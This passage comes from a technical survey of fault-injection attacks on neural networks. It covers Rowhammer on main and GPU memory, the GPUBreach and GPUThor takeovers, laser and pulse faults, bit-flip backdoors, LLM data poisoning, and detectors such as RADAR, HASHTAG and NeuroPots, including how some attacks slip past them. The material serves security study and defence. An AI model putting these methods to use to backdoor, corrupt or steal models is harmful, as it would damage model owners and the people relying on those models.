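The 2019 studies of bit flips in neural networks simulated the faults in software. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan used Rowhammer to cause real ones. They targeted quantized networks in a computer's main memory. The weights of these networks have no exponent bits to flip, so the attack had to flip a series of chosen bits instead. They limited the search for damaging bits to flips the memory could produce. The attack reduced 12 network architectures to random guessing, each within a few minutes.

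Many models run on graphics cards, where Rowhammer was harder to carry out. GPU memory responds more slowly than main memory and refreshes more often, and its row layout is secret. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues were the first to overcome these obstacles on a separate graphics card. They tested three NVIDIA cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each card for 30 hours per bank. An RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, produced eight bit flips, six of them from 0 to 1. A laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6 and an A100 server card produced none.

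The team assumed that attacker and victim take turns on the same card, as some cloud services allow, and tested four of the eight flippable cells against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. Flipping one of these cut ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other four classifiers fell to about 0.1% or less. The other two cells lined up with mantissa bits, and flipping them never lowered any classifier's accuracy by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

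These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, with a different weight on the flippable cell each time. With one of the two damaging cells, the attackers needed only eight attempts on average to remove 99% of the accuracy. The attack did little to 32-bit models, because none of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit.

Some ways of allocating cards to customers prevent this attack. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the memory so that two customers never have data in the same bank, and its confidential computing mode assigns whole cards to one customer. ECC also stops the attack, because the demonstration produced only single-bit flips in separate rows. According to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, NVIDIA pointed out in its notice of 9 July 2025 that the A6000 in the demonstration did not have system-level ECC enabled. The company recommended turning it on, according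 to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

### The 2026 attacks on graphics memory

Three attacks that became public in spring 2026 used the flips to take over the computer. They targeted the page table, a list in memory that maps a program's addresses to physical locations. If a flip alters an entry in the attacker's own page table, one of the attacker's addresses may lead to someone else's memory. If that address leads to another page table, the attacker can rewrite the mappings and so read or change anything on the card.

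The card can also reach the computer's main memory, and through it an attacker can obtain root access (full administrative control). A protection called the IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device may access. GDDRHammer and GeForge, the first two attacks, work only when the IOMMU is off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) succeeded with it on. The attack corrupted messages in the small area that the card may write to, and NVIDIA's driver accepted those messages without checking them.

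The University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach followed with GPUThor in August. Lin and colleagues compiled the flip rates in the table for the A6000, the card common to all five attacks.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, A6000 | ECC | What the flips achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Off | Five image classifiers reduced to about 0.1% accuracy |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Off | Root access, with the IOMMU off |
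| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Off | Root access, even with the IOMMU on; five classifiers ruined by altered program code |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Off | Root access, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Off for this count, on in a separate test | Root access, even with ECC on |

GeForge also caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, compared with 202 on the A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUThor caused flips on three more workstation cards, from about 73,000 per gigabyte on the A4000 to 378,000 on the A5000. The best-known attack on DDR4 main memory causes about 550,000 per gigabyte.

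When run on the same card, GPUThor produced from 143 times (A5000) to 2,602 times (A6000) more flips than GPUHammer. The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000, which is less prone to flips. The improvement over GDDRHammer's published rate on the A6000 is about 150 times, not the 500 in the headline.

Even so, the jump is very large for a method that gives the important rows only about 6.6 times as many activations as GPUHammer did. The narrow margin described above probably explains this. Only a handful of cells are weak enough to flip at 16,000 activations, but a great many ordinary cells flip at roughly 100,000.

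### With ECC on

When flips are this common, more than one sometimes falls within the same 16-byte group. With ECC off, GPUThor reports 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three, across four banks on each of the four cards. The A5000 had 306 of the groups with two flips and both groups with three.

The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in the cloud and the provider did not let them turn it on. In four banks on the A6000, the attack caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked with ECC on all four cards, which is more than the paper shows.

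ECC is still a strong obstacle for an attacker who wants to change model weights unnoticed. The same card produced 57,247 flips in four banks with ECC off, but with ECC on, only one error got through as apparently good data. An attacker who only wants to disrupt service can use the uncorrectable errors, which occurred about once an hour. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as it can on cloud systems, the card is out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

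ECC protects page tables less well than weights. After an uncorrectable error, the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, and the corrupted data remains usable until it stops. A changed weight would be of little use in that time, but a changed page-table entry is enough to gain root access, because the steps take less than one millisecond. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in suitable positions. This route works only with the IOMMU off, while the silent triple flip gave root access with it on. Finding suitable cells took about four days on the A6000, and the attack then took under two minutes.

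NVIDIA issued a second notice on 21 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it advises enabling ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs. OSG, a research-computing consortium, adds in a 2026 bulletin that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem, because the flaw is in the hardware.

### When the fault is only the way in

An attacker with full control of the host does not need Rowhammer to change a model, because the weights are ordinary data that the attacker can overwrite with any values. Zhao and colleagues assumed this power for the fault sneaking attack. The assumption holds after a takeover, but it is hard to defend if the attacker relies on Rowhammer alone, which flips only the bits that the chip's weak cells allow. Full control would also make it simple to rewrite a whole unit, as Tyukin and colleagues did.

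The attacker also no longer has to search the model for damaging bits. A takeover requires flipping bits in a page table, and after that neither the model's number format nor the position of its weak points limits the attacker.

Control of the card also lets an attacker read memory. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. This is one way an attacker could get the white-box knowledge of the weights that most attacks in earlier sections assume but don't explain.

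They also ruined image classifiers without changing the weights. NVIDIA cards multiply matrices using code from a library called cuBLAS, which is held in the card's memory while it runs. The team looked for a branch (an instruction that decides which code runs next) whose removal would damage every model. They removed branches at random for 24 hours, making about 1,000 attempts, and found none. They then tried a search that first eliminated whole sections of code, and found one among 5,436 candidates in under two hours. Removing it reduced the accuracy of five classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, and changed their running time by less than 7%.

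The paper calls this stealthier than changing the weights. The cause is harder to find, since comparing the weights with a clean copy will show no difference, but people will soon notice that the classifier is wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

### Which memory has not been shown vulnerable?

All the graphics cards on which researchers have reported bit flips use GDDR6 and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, introduced in 2020. GPUThor caused no flips on tested cards with GDDR6X (a faster variant), newer GDDR6, or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked type in server cards. The Next Web also reports no flips on GDDR7, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* had already described consumer cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 as apparently safe.

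There is little direct evidence about data-centre cards. GPUHammer found no Rowhammer flips in four banks of an A100, which uses HBM2e. GPUBreach found none on an L4, a smaller server card from the generation after Ampere, so it simulated flips there to test the later stages of its attack. No one has reported a Rowhammer flip on an H100 or on server cards from the next generation, Blackwell.

These cards may still be vulnerable. In tests on laboratory equipment, bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations, so the cells themselves can fail. HBM2e and later types also have ECC inside the memory chip, which corrects single flips before the data reaches the rest of the card. An attack on an A100 may therefore have flipped bits without anyone seeing it. The GPUBreach paper notes that NVIDIA's 2025 notice lists Hopper and Blackwell, the two newest generations, among those that may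 be affected.

The Next Web also relays a report that GPUThor's takeover can still work on the A100. The paper's argument depends on a triple flip, which nobody has reported causing on an A100. The A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, but its ECC has the same weakness to triple flips, so it would also fail to detect one.

### Physical access to a device

Cameras, sensors and other small devices often run models on microcontrollers and store the parameters in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and needs no refresh. Rowhammer as described here doesn't apply to flash, but an attacker may be able to open the device and disturb the chip directly.

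Laser light frees charge in silicon, so a narrow beam can affect a few transistors at a chosen moment. Breier and colleagues used a laser in 2018 to make a microcontroller skip instructions. In *Evaluation of Parameter-Based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (2023), Dumont, Hector and colleagues targeted parameters on a 32-bit microcontroller. They used a variant of Rakin and colleagues' bit-flip attack, and ran simulations to choose the most damaging bits among those the laser could change.

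A laser fault can make a 0 read as a 1 while the chip fetches a value from flash, without changing the stored bit. If the device reads the weight from flash for every input, the attacker has to fire the laser each time. If it copies the weights into working memory at start-up, one fault during the copying corrupts the model until the next restart, as a Rowhammer flip would.

An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces currents in the chip's wiring. The equipment can be much cheaper than a laser bench, but the pulse affects a larger area and gives less control over which bits change. *The Weight of a Bit*, a 2026 study, tested such pulses on a memory chip that held image classifiers in four number formats. The 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy after a single injection, while the 8-bit and 4-bit integer versions generally held up better. This result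 agrees with the simulations of random flips and matters more here because an attacker with a coil can't easily choose which bit to flip.

Disturbing the voltage or the clock is less precise still. A chip works in steps timed by a clock, and its circuits need time to settle on each result, especially when the voltage is low. If an attacker briefly lowers the voltage or shortens a step, the chip may store a result before it is ready. This usually causes a wrong sum or a skipped instruction somewhere in the program, though a low enough voltage can also corrupt bits in memory on the chip.

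Most voltage and clock faults, and Breier's laser fault, corrupt the computation rather than the stored parameters. In the one-parameter classifier, a fault might corrupt a single addition, so that the input 1 scores −1 and is classified as N. The next person who submits a 1 gets P again, whereas they would still get N if the stored b had changed to −2. An attacker who uses computation faults must therefore be present and time a fault correctly for each input they want misclassified.

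The altered cuBLAS code in GPUBreach is an exception. It changes the computation without changing θ, but persists like a parameter fault because the instructions are also stored in memory and the GPU runs the same altered copy for every input.

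## Is fault injection harder to carry out than evasion or poisoning?

For an attacker who can reach a model only over the internet, fault injection is much harder than evasion and probably harder than poisoning. The main obstacles are getting onto the machine that runs the model and flipping the right bits. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues also cited the global effect of a parameter change and the large number of parameters, but neither works well as a general explanation.

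### How hard is the calculation?

Changing a model's parameters can affect its answers to every input. This hinders only an attacker who wants to change some answers and keep the rest the same, as in the fault sneaking attack. It helps an attacker who wants to ruin the model, because the same few bit flips spoil the answers for every user.

A large number of parameters need not add much work. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every parameter at once, and an evasion attacker needs a similar pass through the same network for the pixels. Extra parameters also give the attacker more ways to succeed. Zhao and colleagues could not redirect four images at once by changing only the last layer's biases, but by changing its 2,000 weights they redirected eight every time.

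They also describe their solutions as "much less expensive" than those of earlier evasion attacks, which surprised them because their problem has more dimensions. Both steps in each round of their search can be computed directly from formulas, so the program never has to run a second search inside the first. The paper gives no running times, so we don't know how much less computation their method needs. Computation was not much of an obstacle in later work either. Guo and colleagues searched a model with 14 billion parameters in under 20 minutes.

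Zhao and colleagues note that tuning a laser or locating the right bits in memory can take a long time, so they designed their attack to change few parameters. But their threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't face this difficulty.

### What are the odds of finding the right cell?

Rowhammer can flip only the weak cells of a particular chip. The attacker first has to test their own memory to find these cells, and the victim's data must later land on them. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB, or 32,768 bits. A page can go almost anywhere in memory, but each bit keeps its position within the page, so an attacker who wants to flip the 5,000th bit of a page needs a page-sized piece of memory whose 5,000th cell is flippable.

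One GiB of memory holds 262,144 such pieces. Suppose each cell is flippable with probability p, independently of the others, and ignore the fact that a cell normally flips in only one direction. The chance that at least one piece can flip a given position is then

1 − (1 − p)^262,144

If 0.01 cells per million are flippable, p is 0.00000001, and the chance for one given position is about 262,144 × 0.00000001, or 0.26%. For two given positions in the same page, the calculation uses p² instead of p.

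| Flippable cells per million | One exact position | Two exact positions in the same page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26% | Practically zero |
| 0.11 | 2.8% | Practically zero |
| 33 | 99.98% | 0.03% |
| 2,065 | Practically 100% | 67% |

Abumandour and colleagues cite a study of 40 DDR4 modules, and the last three rates are the lowest, median and highest in that study. The median module has about one flippable cell per page. An attacker is nearly certain to find a match for one chosen bit in that module, but very unlikely to find a match for two bits in the same page. If half the flippable cells flip from 0 to 1 and the other half from 1 to 0, the chances of a match in the median module fall to 98.7% for one bit and about 0.007% for two.

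Chosen bits are much easier to match when they are in different pages, because each page can go to a different piece of memory. By the same calculation, 28 chosen bits in 28 different pages would all have a match on the median module about 99.5% of the time, or 69% of the time if each bit must also flip in a particular direction. Abumandour and colleagues' formula for this case gives far lower odds because it assumes that memory is divided equally among the bits in advance, which an attacker has no reason to do.

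Every module in that study had a rate above 0.01 flips per million cells. The rate on graphics memory started lower, at about 0.002 per million in GPUHammer (16 flips per gigabyte). A year later, GPUThor reached about 14 per million on the same type of card, which makes placement a much smaller obstacle there.

### When the chosen bits can't flip

Many attack designs choose which bits to flip without checking whether any memory could flip them. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, compared several designs with the weak cells in real memory. Scanning 128 megabytes took them 94 minutes. At that rate, a gigabyte would take about twelve and a half hours.

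In one such stretch of DDR3 memory they found 381,962 flippable cells, or 0.036% of the total. They estimated a 3% chance of a match for two given positions in one page, assuming 34 flippable cells per page. The average was about 12, which would make the chance only 0.4%. In their tests they always found a match for a single bit and never for several bits in the same page.

The table shows how this affects three ways of installing a backdoor in an 8-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. BadNets is normally a poisoning attack, but here the attacker would have to flip bits to produce its weights.

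| Method | Bits chosen | Bits the memory could flip | Attack success rate with all chosen bits | Attack success rate with the possible flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 172,891 | 33 | 99.98% | 2.63% |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | 44 | 1 | 95.43% | 4.71% |
| Tol and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 94.62% | 92.67% |

Targeted Bit Trojan failed because it changes only the last layer, which in ResNet-20 fits into one page of memory. All 44 bits it targeted were therefore in the same page, and only one of them could be flipped.

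Tol and colleagues built the one-flip-per-page limit into their search. They divide the network's pages into as many groups as they allow flips, and in each group they pick the weight with the largest gradient. They adjust these weights and the trigger together, giving equal importance to images with and without the trigger. Every so often they reduce each weight's change to a single bit. If the search would change 1101 to 1010, for example, three bits differ, so they flip only the highest of the three and get 1001. This makes the backdoor temporarily worse, and the search then adjusts to it.

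The method needed many more bit flips in larger networks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet needed 1,475 flips, each in a separate page that had to be placed in a suitable part of memory. The trigger then worked on 96.2% of images, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 68.9%.

### Unintended flips

Hammering a page can flip its other weak cells too. Tol and colleagues reduced these unintended flips to about four per target page and expected them to do little harm in an 8-bit network. The harm was small for ResNet-20, whose clean accuracy was 91.2% with only the chosen flips and 89.0% on the real memory.

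Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, found much more damage when they reran two earlier attacks on three DDR4 modules from different makers. One of them was OneFlip, which had barely affected clean accuracy in its inventors' tests. On a 32-bit VGG-16 with an intact accuracy of 93.3%, the results were:

| Module | Pages with flippable cells | Clean accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success rate |
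|---|---|---|---|
| A (SK Hynix) | 7.1% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| B (Micron) | 36.7% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| C (Samsung) | 60.9% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

The attack chose one harmless bit, but an unintended flip can hit the exponent of another weight in the same page. A 4 KiB page holds 1,024 32-bit weights whatever the size of the network, so the number of weights per page can't explain why VGG-16 was damaged more than the smaller ResNet-20, though Roy and colleagues suggest it does.

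They also reran the method from *Don't Knock!* on 8-bit networks. In VGG-16, the trigger worked on only about 63% of images. On module B, the attack hammered 112 pages to get one intended flip in each, but flipped 3,409 bits in total. In ResNet-20, the trigger worked on 83% to 87% of images, but clean accuracy averaged 80.4%, compared with 90.7% for the intact network.

The ROBBIN attack starts from a map of the memory module's weak cells. For each page of the model, it scores the available pieces of memory by how much their bit flips should help the backdoor. It then tests the model with each of the 20 best candidates, including any unwanted flips the candidate would cause. It keeps the candidate that raises the attack success rate most without pushing clean accuracy below a set limit, then moves on to the next page until the trigger works often enough.

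This method achieved success rates of about 90% on all three modules for both networks, with 32-bit and 8-bit weights, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, it needed 13 to 16 memory pages, while the older method needed 45 to 50. An attacker can therefore plan around unintended flips, but only with a map of the victim's own memory module and full knowledge of the model.

The faults account for only part of the 90%. When Roy and colleagues kept the ResNet-20 weights away from the weak cells of module B, the trigger alone sent 62% of images to the target class in the 8-bit network and 49% in the 32-bit one, compared with 95% and 90% with the faults. An attacker who could alter the images but had no access to the memory could therefore have achieved more than half of the effect.

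### An attack that accepts any flip

According to Abumandour and colleagues, most earlier attacks on parameters assume that the attacker knows the parameter values, can flip the exact bits that the search selected, and can rely on the parameters staying the same afterwards. CoarseHammer makes none of these assumptions because it can use a flip in any bit of the small high-precision groups.

This greatly improves the odds of placement on memory with few weak cells. At 0.01 flippable cells per million, the chance of finding a match in 1 GiB rises from 0.26% for one exact bit to between 94.8% and 100% for any target bit, depending on which of six small networks the attacker targets. Even the lowest chance is high because the pages holding that network's biases contain about 1,130 target bits each on average, or 35 biases of 32 bits.

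On the median module, an attacker who needs one exact bit will almost certainly find a match even without CoarseHammer. CoarseHammer helps there mainly because the attacker doesn't have to know which bit to look for.

Abumandour and colleagues compared CoarseHammer with three earlier attacks on simulated memory with 0.01 to 10 flippable cells per million. At the lowest rate, CoarseHammer reduced models to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, while the other attacks never did. At the higher rates, it did so more often than the others on every network. When success required only a 10% relative loss of accuracy, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in four of 24 comparisons. All the simulated rates were below the median for the 40 real modules, so the test favoured an attack that can work with few flippable cells.

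To test the third assumption, they kept training six networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and flipped up to four bits at the start of each epoch. Four of the networks reached chance accuracy in every run. ResNet18 and ResNet50 recovered some accuracy between flips, but ResNet18's average accuracy still fell from about 95% to 16%, and ResNet50's from about 96% to 25%.

The attack also worked on a real desktop computer with current software and target row refresh. The table shows median accuracies for nine of the ten models from the simulations when the attacker used 16 page-sized pieces of memory.

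| Model | Before | After | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Four language models | 56.5% to 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% |

Each time the victim loaded a language model, an average of 64 to 67 bit flips landed in its target parameters. Stray flips can also hit other data and crash the program, but they did so in fewer than 3% of loads for the image and audio networks and never for the language models.

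CoarseHammer still requires the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine and to hammer the same physical memory. The attacker must also know the model's architecture, which earlier researchers have recovered from the timing of a neighbouring program or, for language models, through ordinary queries. CoarseHammer can only ruin a model, so an attacker who wants a backdoor still needs the weights and a detailed map of the memory. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on computers whose processor and built-in graphics chip share memory, and it again assumes a publicly available model and a program on the same machine.

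### What do evasion and poisoning cost?

Evasion often requires only the access an ordinary customer has. An attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses 121 queries to work out how to alter an image. It succeeded in 97% of attempts against GPT-5, 85% against Gemini and 70% against Claude, for about $0.15 to $0.21 in fees per image. An older method with the same number of queries succeeded at most 1% of the time. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) estimates that impersonating someone to Amazon's face-recognition service costs $0.20 in query fees for the first target and $0.10 for each later one.

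Some kinds of evasion take far more queries. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class and sees only the model's chosen label generally needs 10,000 to 50,000 queries, according to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025). Services also limit how fast customers can send requests. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the limits for Microsoft's Azure Face as 20 requests a minute on the free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. At those rates, 10,000 queries take over eight hours on the free tier and about 17 minutes on a paid one.

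Attackers can reduce the number of queries by preparing the attack on another model. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* started one label-only attack from a pattern computed on such a model, which cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half the images needed 12 or fewer. When the attacker will accept any wrong answer, a few queries can be enough. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an average of 3.29 queries per image against a ResNet-50, compared with 244 for an older method.

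The attacker pays these costs for every image, unless they have a universal perturbation. At $0.15 each, a million altered images would cost $150,000, and the attacker still couldn't affect images that other people submit. A successful memory fault has no extra cost per input.

Poisoning can also change how a model responds to other people's inputs, and it may require little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made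 up 0.00016% of the training text.

Earlier researchers had expected the attacker to need a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. When Souly and colleagues poisoned later training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

Writing 250 documents is easy, but the attacker also has to get them into a developer's training data and wait for the developer to train and release the model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that normally follows, and in a related experiment further training on clean data gradually weakened it. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated backdoors might need more documents.

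Fault injection looks easier than evasion or poisoning when the attacker can already run a program on the machine that hosts the model or has physical access to the device, particularly if the model has finished training and someone else controls its inputs. Most people who want to fool a model don't have that access. The evasion experiments above include attacks on live commercial services, whereas researchers have demonstrated parameter faults on copies of models that they ran themselves. There seems to be no public report of anyone outside research using a memory fault to alter a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because restarting the program would erase the fault before anyone thought to look for it.

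## Are altered parameters harder to detect?

Altered parameters are easy to overlook because an owner who inspects the model's inputs, training data and saved file will find nothing wrong. But comparing the parameters in memory with the saved file immediately shows that they were changed.

Some people call parameter attacks hard to detect because they leave little evidence. Evasion leaves an altered photograph to study and poisoning leaves odd training examples, but a restart erases the only trace of a memory fault. The model's answers may not reveal the fault either. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) warns that bit flips that change the answers for only some inputs can go unnoticed for a long time.

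A fault that wrecks the whole model is much harder to miss, as long as somebody looks at the answers.

### What can a test set show?

Suppose a model gets 95% of 10,000 labelled test inputs right. The standard error is the typical gap between the accuracy on a random sample like this and the model's accuracy on all inputs. Here it is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022

or 0.22 percentage points. OneFlip lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06 points, about a quarter of the standard error. If the owner drew fresh test inputs each time, chance alone would usually produce bigger differences than that. The owner would need about 530,000 labelled inputs before a loss of 0.06 points equalled two standard errors.

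It works much better to reuse the same 10,000 inputs and store the model's answer to each. A loss of 0.06 points means six more errors, so at least six answers must differ from the stored ones. An intact model should repeat its answers exactly, so even one difference is suspicious, and the owner doesn't need labels to see it. (Some software adds numbers in a varying order, and the tiny rounding differences can tip a near-tie between two classes.)

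Storing the logits as well would reveal smaller changes. In the earlier OneFlip example, the altered weight cut the logit lead of "dog" on an ordinary image from 11.935 to 11.86 without changing the answer.

This kind of test cannot find a fault that doesn't affect the chosen inputs. In most trials, the unit that Tyukin and colleagues added produced exactly zero for every validation image, so the logits on those images would have matched the stored ones. To detect the change, the owner would have had to include an input close to the trigger, and only the attacker knows the trigger.

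### Comparing memory with the saved copy

Checking the parameters themselves avoids this problem. A deployed model's parameters should not change, so the owner has an exact reference, and any difference from it is an error regardless of its effect on the model's answers. A defender against evasion has no original to compare a new photograph with, so a detector has to judge from the picture alone whether someone altered it. Checking against a reference doesn't help with poisoning either, because a poisoned model's parameters match the reference.

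A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB. A graphics card that reads 1 TB per second needs

16 GB / 1,000 GB per second = 0.016 seconds

to read them all, or 16 milliseconds. This is a lower bound for a full check. The program must also compare the weights with a clean copy or compute a hash, a short number that depends on all the data. If the program checks once a minute, the reading takes up about 0.03% of the card's time. A check before every generated word would be far more expensive. A language model that serves one user reads most of its weights for each token anyway, so a separate check would roughly double the reading.

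Designers of detectors have therefore tried to check fewer weights, keep less information about them, or combine the check with inference.

### Checksums and hashes

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, check 8-bit weights as they arrive from main memory, just before the processor uses them. The program divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up each group and keeps two bits of the sum M:

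S₁ = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

S₂ = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping a weight's top bit changes M by 128, so it always changes S₂.

For example, a group with the weights 3, −20, 41 and 7 has a sum of 31, and both bits are 0. If the top bit of the 3 flips, the weight becomes −125 and the sum becomes −97. Dividing −97 by 128 or by 256 and rounding down gives −1, which is odd, so both bits become 1 and the program raises an alarm.

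Two flips can cancel, though. If the top bit of the −20 also flips, that weight becomes 108 and the sum returns to 31. To stop attackers from arranging this, Li and colleagues use a secret key that determines whether each weight is added or subtracted. They also group weights that are far apart in the layer. Some pairs of flips still cancel, but the attacker can't tell which ones.

Two bits per group are enough against progressive bit search because it nearly always flips top bits. In 100 simulated attacks with ten flips each, all 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 hit a top bit, as did 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. Changes to lower bits often escape detection. Flipping a bit worth 16, for example, changes S₂ only if the sum crosses a multiple of 128, which happens about one time in eight. Attackers who avoid the top bits need about 30 flips in the second-highest bits of ResNet-20 to do as much damage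 as ten in the top bits. A third bit per group also catches flips in the second-highest bits.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a hash that reacts to every bit of a weight. It goes through a layer one byte at a time:

hᵢ = T(hᵢ₋₁ XOR xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th weight, hᵢ is the hash so far, and XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. T is a table of the numbers from 0 to 255 in shuffled order.

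For example, with two-bit numbers, let T turn 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1, and start from a hash of 0. The weights 1, 3, 2 give the hashes 0, 1, 1, so the owner stores the final 1. If a fault changes the second weight from 3 to 1, the hashes become 0, 0, 3, and the final value no longer matches. Changing a single weight always changes the final hash, because T never turns two different numbers into the same one. If the attacker also changes the third weight, only one of its four possible values, 3, would bring the final hash back to 1. With 8-bit numbers, the chance that the final hash still matches is 1 in 256 for each hashed layer in which several weights change.

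HASHTAG hashes only the layers an attacker is most likely to target. It ranks layers with gradients, much as an attacker would. Hashing between one and five layers was enough to detect all 50 progressive bit search attacks on each of six networks. HASHTAG never flagged an intact model, because a hash can't change while the weights stay the same.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers the program hashes, but they ran the ordinary bit search, which is not designed to avoid those layers. An attacker who did avoid them would escape the check. Liu and colleagues also found the usual targets hard to predict. They attacked ResNet-20 three times with different sample images, and no layer had a bit flipped in all three attacks.

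### Planted weak points

Liu and colleagues respond to this by choosing the attacker's targets in advance. Their method, NeuroPots, plants "honey neurons", units whose outgoing weights a gradient search is especially likely to select. The program then needs to check only those weights.

The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the output of the unit that the weight comes from, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the sum that the weight feeds into. If the defender raises a unit's output from 0.5 to 2 and the second factor stays the same, the slopes for all its outgoing weights become four times as steep. The bit search ranks bits by slope, so it is much more likely to pick one of those weights. The defender can make this change directly or with brief retraining.

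In a ResNet-34, the weights leading out of honey neurons make up about 0.5% of the total. The defender keeps clean copies of these weights in protected memory and can replace corrupted ones while the model runs. If all the flips landed on these weights, replacing the corrupted ones restores the model completely.

The method depends on how the attacker chooses bits. Liu and colleagues consider a "basic" attacker who knows nothing of the defence, an "expert" who knows the principle, and an "oracle" who knows exactly where the honey neurons are. They don't attempt to restore the model after an oracle's attack, because that attacker can avoid the honey neurons entirely. Deep Neural Lesion picks weights by size and never computes a gradient, so a trap for gradient searches is not especially likely to draw its flips.

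Abumandour and colleagues argue that RADAR, HASHTAG and NeuroPots would all miss CoarseHammer, because these detectors protect the weights or bits that a search would choose, while CoarseHammer flips bits in the small high-precision groups. They did not test the three detectors, but their argument is sound for the designs as published. Checking the rest of the parameters as well would probably add little overhead, though, because everything except the quantized weights takes up less than 0.04% of the parameter memory in their four language models.

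### Attacks on the model's code

Comparing the weights also doesn't detect changes to the instructions that use them. Developers sometimes compile a model into a standalone program, and an attacker can then flip bits in its code. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *BitShield* that defences for models running in frameworks such as PyTorch don't protect these compiled programs, and built the first defence that does.

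*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) describes BitShield, a defence in which the protected program monitors gradients during inference and stops if they leave an expected range. A checksum guards the monitoring code, since an attacker could otherwise disable it with another bit flip. Yan and colleagues point out that this approach fails for quantized models whose gradients the program can't compute. They also knew of no defence for the mathematical libraries that many models share, the kind of code that the GPUBreach team altered on a graphics card.

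An owner can't rely on a crash to reveal damaged code. Yan's team reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in one such library, OpenBLAS, while it ran a ResNet-50. Only 233 of the changes had any effect. Of these, 148 caused a crash or a timeout, and the other 85 left the program running with lower accuracy.

### A second model as a check

Other detectors check for odd behaviour instead of examining the stored bits, so in principle they can detect faults in the weights, the code or the computation.

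*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) runs a small checker network beside the main one. If the two disagree about an input, the main network processes it again, and the system accepts the second answer whatever it is. The extra computation comes from the checker and the repeated runs. If the main network is nearly perfect, a checker with 1% of its size and 80% accuracy adds about 21%, because a fifth of the inputs need a second run. A checker with 5% of the size and 92% accuracy adds only 13%, but one with 10% of the size and 94% accuracy adds 16%.

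Repeating the calculation helps detect a momentary fault, such as one caused by a laser pulse during one addition. Li and colleagues assume that the same fault won't occur in two consecutive runs, partly because Rowhammer takes minutes to prepare. But a flipped bit in a stored parameter is still there for the second run.

Abumandour and colleagues tested this with CoarseHammer, using a checker half the size of the main model. The system flagged 9% of inputs before the attack and more than 96% after 20 flips in each of the two models, but it could not restore the correct answers.

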